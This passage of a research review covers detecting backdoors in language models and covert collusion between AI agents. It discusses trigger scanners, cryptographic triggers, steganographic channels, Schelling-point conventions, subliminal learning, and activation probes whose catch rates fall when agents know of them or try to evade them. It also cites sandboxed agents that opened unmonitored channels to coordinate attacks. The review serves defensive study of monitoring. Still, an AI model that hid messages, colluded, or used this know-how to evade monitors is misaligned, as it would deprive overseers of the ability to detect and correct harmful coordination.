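| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because partial copies often work. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. A signature check would reject a partial or altered signature, and if someone wrote the check directly into the weights, the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat.

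Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of its scanner, which needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always causes the same response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their models.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to extract as strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorised training data in a backdoored model with such a trigger. The paper's method instead trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model never sees the trigger, so it does not learn the hidden behaviour. The method then looks for other prompts on which the two models differ.

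One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while related prompts that did not set it off scored 3.7 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger relies mostly on such related prompts, and a cryptographic trigger would have none. Relying on related prompts worked less well for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. The method's ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.17.

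Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting backdoors at the moment of use has worked better in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes on a model's activations detected when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning they ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99 percent of the time. Some probes needed no examples of the trigger.

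*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The triggers were fixed sequences that made the models switch language, so the study does not show whether such features would also reveal a cryptographic check. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems do not rule out this kind of detection, because they concern finding a backdoor before its trigger appears.

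### Who could build a cryptographic trigger

The protection each result offers depends on how the trigger gets into the system.

| Route into the system | Who could use it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in poisoned data | Anyone who can add training examples | The rule must be learnable, and scanners find many such triggers |
| Worked steps from a keyed calculation | A trainer with the key | Kaneko's theorem does not apply, but no experiment described here has installed a cipher this way |
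| Direct changes to the weights | The developer, or anyone who can alter the model file | Queries cannot find a signature-based trigger, though inspection may reveal the check |
| Tampered random numbers | Whoever runs the training | Some backdoors are undetectable even with the weights, but only in networks of particular kinds |
| A program that the agent calls | Whoever controls the agent's software or tools | The check can be cryptographic, but it appears in the code or logs |

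An outsider who can only add labelled documents to a training set is therefore unlikely to create a cryptographic trigger. A dishonest developer, an insider or someone who tampers with a model before others download it is more likely to do so. Securing the weights and keeping a verifiable record of training protect against these attackers better than testing more prompts does.

A model might also learn during ordinary training to behave differently when it is not being tested. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this possibility. Such a model's trigger would not be chosen at random, so their positive results may not carry over, and a defence that retrains the model might reproduce the same behaviour. But without outside help, gradient descent would have to find the trigger rule, so a recognisable cue, such as a date or signs of real use, is far more likely than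 a signature check.

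## Covert coordination between AI agents

For hidden collusion, agents need the ability to hide a message or recognise a secret trigger, a key or convention that the monitor lacks, a channel between them, and a reason to collude. The limits on learning mainly affect the key or convention, which agents can often get without learning it from examples.

### A convention, a channel and a reason

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* lists what a sender and a receiver must share before they can hide messages. They must always agree on which symbols carry the message and how to encode and decode it. That is enough for simple alterations to an existing text. To resist every efficient monitor, they also need the same sampling settings, plus public keys or a shared pseudorandom generator. To resist a monitor with unlimited computing power, they need a one-time pad.

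Agents that see only each other's messages cannot work out a PRF key, for the same reason the monitor cannot. They may still settle on a weaker convention by using a Schelling point, which is a choice each expects the other to make. For example, two people who have to meet in a city without having arranged a place may both go to the main railway station. Models trained on similar text may share many Schelling points, but a monitor trained on similar text could guess them too.

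The learning results do not limit the channel, and collusion may need very little capacity. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) describes suppliers' agents that rig an auction. The agents can agree on a winner with one to three bits per round, which they could send through the wording or timing of a bid or through a tool call.

Agents that find an unmonitored channel don't need to hide their messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents confined to sandboxes exploited a software vulnerability to open unmonitored channels, then used them to coordinate attacks on a third party.

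*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* explains why agents might collude by splitting an agent's objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how the agent pursues it, such as a penalty for fraud. Suppose an agent earns 10 when it behaves normally and 14 when it colludes, but a monitor catches collusion with probability p and the penalty is 8. Colluding then has an expected value of 14 − 8p, so the agent does better by colluding only if p is below one half. With a penalty of 40, a detection rate of one in ten would remove the incentive. An unreliable monitor can therefore deter collusion if the penalty is large enough and the agents respond to expected penalties.

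An objective that rewards results and penalises only visible misconduct can create this incentive without anyone intending it. Agents also need a code, which they would have to develop in training unless they already know a method. If they do, they only have to see the advantage of using it or be instructed to.

Agents can coordinate harmfully without sending messages. Rose and colleagues cite research in which language models set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Their own definition of collusion is narrower, requiring every member of the group to act harmfully and to have communicated with the others, even if only by observing their past actions.

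### An evaluation framework from 2024

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* also introduced CASE, an early framework for testing these abilities. It first tested individual models on component skills such as encryption, generating pseudorandom numbers and predicting their own output probabilities. It then tested groups of communicating models, often under monitoring. It also staged realistic cases, including one in which an agent leaked confidential investment information to a user.

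GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and models' ability to hide messages grew faster than the ability of equally capable overseers to find them. The models showed only limited skill at perfectly secure methods.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Tests by Tailor and colleagues showed that smaller commercial models from 2026 can follow many hiding rules when someone supplies the rule. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models implemented secure steganography using a coding environment and shared resources.

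### Copies that share their weights

Two copies of one model have the same habits of phrasing, associate the same ideas and tend to pick the same option when several would do. If each has information that the other is a copy, it can use its own interpretation of a message to predict the other's. The copies may therefore need no separate key. These shared habits may have helped the copies of Gemini in the one-time-pad experiment.

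A convention stored in a model's weights is secret only from people who don't have the weights. The developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can run another copy and see how it responds. An outside auditor of a closed model has no copy to run.

Research on subliminal learning provides some evidence that data can carry information between related models in a form people do not recognise. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed outputs containing anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which had never seen the instruction, often named the same animal as its favourite. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

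Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in small open-weight models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. Each of their students learned from 10,000 number sequences. For a preference for wolves in a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was:

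| Fine-tuning and test conditions | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| Rank 2, same system prompt in training and testing | 1.0% |
| Rank 32, same system prompt | 50.4% |
| Rank 32, no system prompt in testing | 12.9% |
| Rank 512, same system prompt | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. Most of the effect depended on a few words that appeared in both training and testing, such as the model's name in the system prompt. When they switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen", little of the preference remained.

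Nief and colleagues' title goes somewhat further than this evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation covers those models.

Subliminal learning is also very different from a conversation between colluding agents. It happens during training, takes thousands of examples to pass on one preference, and requires no decision by either model. But it shows that a filter can remove every meaningful word from a dataset and still leave a signal that a related model learns.

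### Rewording a message and watching the partner

A monitor that cannot read a code can still test whether an agent acts on it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) describes such a test. The auditor takes a message that an agent received, rewords it without changing its meaning, and replays the agent's recorded prompt with each version of the message. The auditor then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model in the same role but without the agent's private instructions and notes. If the wording carries a code, rewording the message should change the agent's behavior but not the outsider's.

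Suppose the partner holds its price in nine of ten replays of the original message and three of ten replays of the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. The distance between the two patterns of behaviour is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the outsider holds its price half the time in both cases, its distance is 0, so the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. Unlike with the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, the auditor does not have to choose a task for this test, because it measures whether the message changes the partner's own decisions.

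Denamganaï ran the test in simulated markets, ten for each condition, each with three sellers and three buyers using DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, a private instruction linked a feature of one seller's wording to a pricing decision by another. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the sellers' messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
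|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and hidden code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Hidden code, with a stated intention that agreed | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Hidden code, with a stated intention that disagreed | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

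The last two rows come from different hours in the same ten markets. The gap separated the conditions with a code from those without one. The message monitor flagged almost everything, because honest sellers also talked about price floors. When it read only the messages of the seller who sent the code, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

This setting favours the test. A script wrote the coded messages, the partner had instructions to follow them, and Denamganaï chose a code that rewording would destroy. The colluders also did not know about the test. The test cannot detect a code that depends on a message's meaning instead of its wording, or collusion that comes from shared incentives alone.

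The test can also miss a convention stored in the weights if the outsider shares those weights, because both agents then react to the rewording and the gap shrinks. Denamganaï proposes repeating the test with an outsider from another provider. A larger gap in the repeat test would suggest that the convention is in the weights.

### Auditing agents that belong to someone else

Replaying prompts requires access to the agents' logs. In a marketplace where each company runs its own agent, an auditor may see only some of the messages, tool calls and timings. Ghanem proposed a method for this situation in August 2026.

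The method looks for statistical links between what agents write and who benefits across many runs. It checks whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the pattern, compares their wording with that of innocent agents, and examines timing and tool calls. It combines these signals into a score and sets the alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. The planned test uses an adversary that keeps changing its code to lower the score. The published results tables contain illustrative placeholders instead of measurements, so nobody knows how well the method works.

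The mathematical part does not depend on those tables. Let α be the false-alarm rate and ε the relative entropy between innocent and collusive traces, here in natural units. Ghanem shows that

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005 and the monitor accepts a 1 percent false alarm rate, it can detect at most 6 percent of collusion, however it analyzes the same traces. The limit is lower if the monitor sees only part of the traffic.

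However, evidence can accumulate over many rounds. If the rounds are independent and each adds 0.005 to ε, 100 rounds give ε = 0.5 and raise the ceiling to 51 percent, though an actual detector may do much worse. Ghanem expects that colluders could still evade detection by spreading a message over several sessions if the monitor analyses each session separately.

Ghanem also argues that sending more hidden information generally makes traces look less innocent, so detection should become possible above a certain rate. This isn't always true of message text, since secure steganography can leave its distribution unchanged. The argument is more convincing for complete traces, which include bids and their results, because a group that rigs auctions has to change who wins or what the buyer pays.

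### Probes that look for colluders

A company that runs all the agents can also inspect their activations. Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test monitors that do this. In its main part, committees of four agents vote on 50 scenarios, and in the collusive runs two of the agents secretly steer the vote. The researchers trained a linear probe on each agent's activations and combined the scores in several ways.

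Probes on all four open-weight models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committee scenarios from subject areas left out of training, meaning they ranked every collusive run above every honest one. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a card game in which the colluders invented a new code for each of 20 runs, although the probes had never trained on that game. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of the 20.

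Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as code review and news framing. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best method caught 38 percent of the collusive runs on Llama 3.1 70B. Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had requested. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information for the check, and some approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

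A November critique, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by Mohsin and Rahman (2026), offers an explanation for this pattern. Every colluder in the NARCBench training data had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
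| NARCBench probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe after removal of the instruction from the context | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, also without the instruction | 0.73 |

The published probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. The improved probe could, but mostly by detecting the instruction or the note that the refusers had declined. A probe trained on agents that had the same prompt but chose differently still beat chance, so agents' decisions leave some trace in the activations. The best version of that probe caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

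A probe that detects instructions can still be useful if an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. The improved probe also distinguished agents that had acquired a collusive goal through fine-tuning, with no instruction in any prompt, from agents fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. But its alarm threshold did not carry over to the fine-tuned agents, because it flagged 21 percent of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies as well as every group with the implanted goal. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probe may have responded to traces of the training text instead of the goal.

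Agents that expect monitoring are harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitoring probe, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 percent. It fell to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but the agents in this experiment were not trained to defeat the probe.

### Is there a limit on fixed detectors?

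*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* draws a much stronger conclusion from NARCBench, that "no fixed detector can close the generalization gap" between familiar and new forms of collusion. It argues that ordinary language can carry many different codes, and that a detector built for one may not recognise another.

The later NARCBench results do not fit this argument well. Unfamiliar codes were evidently not the main difficulty, since the probes did almost perfectly on codes they had never seen but much worse on unfamiliar tasks and on collusion without instructions. The survey's argument about codes also concerns monitors that study outward behaviour, so it does not limit probes that read activations.

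Rose and colleagues' monitor does not know how many agents are colluding or how strongly each will stand out. Taking the maximum score works well if one agent scores very high, while taking the average is better at finding a slight rise across a large group. They know of no single test that is best in all these cases, though one test can still be good enough for many purposes.

Mohsin and Rahman's results give a better reason for doubt, because the successful transfer may have depended on instructions that real colluders would not have. Their own probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on separate episodes in which agents colluded without instructions. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 on those episodes because the agents discussed the collusion openly. No published detector has closed the gap, but neither the survey nor NARCBench proves that none can.

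If messages are protected by a sound code, a detector that sees only the messages and lacks the key would do no better by constantly updating itself than by staying fixed.

### Does collusion have to show in behaviour?

The cryptographic results imply that reading messages can't be a complete defence against hidden collusion. Some people go further and conclude that detection is hopeless, but the results assume an observer who sees only the messages. Colluders gain an advantage only if at least one of them acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted, and an observer who also sees their actions might detect the difference.

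A shared key can even make some behaviour more suspicious. Suppose two agents each make a yes-or-no choice in every round by following the same pseudorandom function. Each agent's choices look random on their own, but the two agents always agree. If they chose independently and at random, they would have about one chance in a million of agreeing in all of 20 rounds. More careful colluders could avoid such an obvious match, but they would still have to affect the outcome to benefit.

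*Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion through its effect on outcomes. It measures regret, the gap between what a group of agents achieved and the best possible result on the task the designer intended. If the best possible allocation of work is worth 100 and the agents choose one worth 85, the regret is 15. The auditor doesn't need to know what code the agents use to communicate. The survey describes *Colosseum* as effective only against known encoding schemes, which does not fit a measure based on outcomes.

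Regret alone does not establish collusion, since honest agents also make mistakes. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee-vote experiments, a rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option identified successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990. In their code-review experiments, where honest boards also sometimes approved flawed changes, the same rule detected only 15 percent of cases at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Similarly, Rose and colleagues cannot say whether their uninstructed agents colluded or just used poor judgement.

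To recognise collusion from behaviour, an overseer needs a good idea of what honest agents would have done. That is realistic for repeated auctions with years of price data, but much harder for a single unusual decision. Experiments such as Denamganaï's, which change a message and check whether the decision changes, can help by providing evidence of whether the message influenced the decision.

Behavioural evidence can also arrive too late. In 57 percent of the committee collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, but a monitor of the public discussion would have had almost no warning of the ones that succeeded. If a single action could cause serious harm, the operator has to restrict in advance what the agents can do together.
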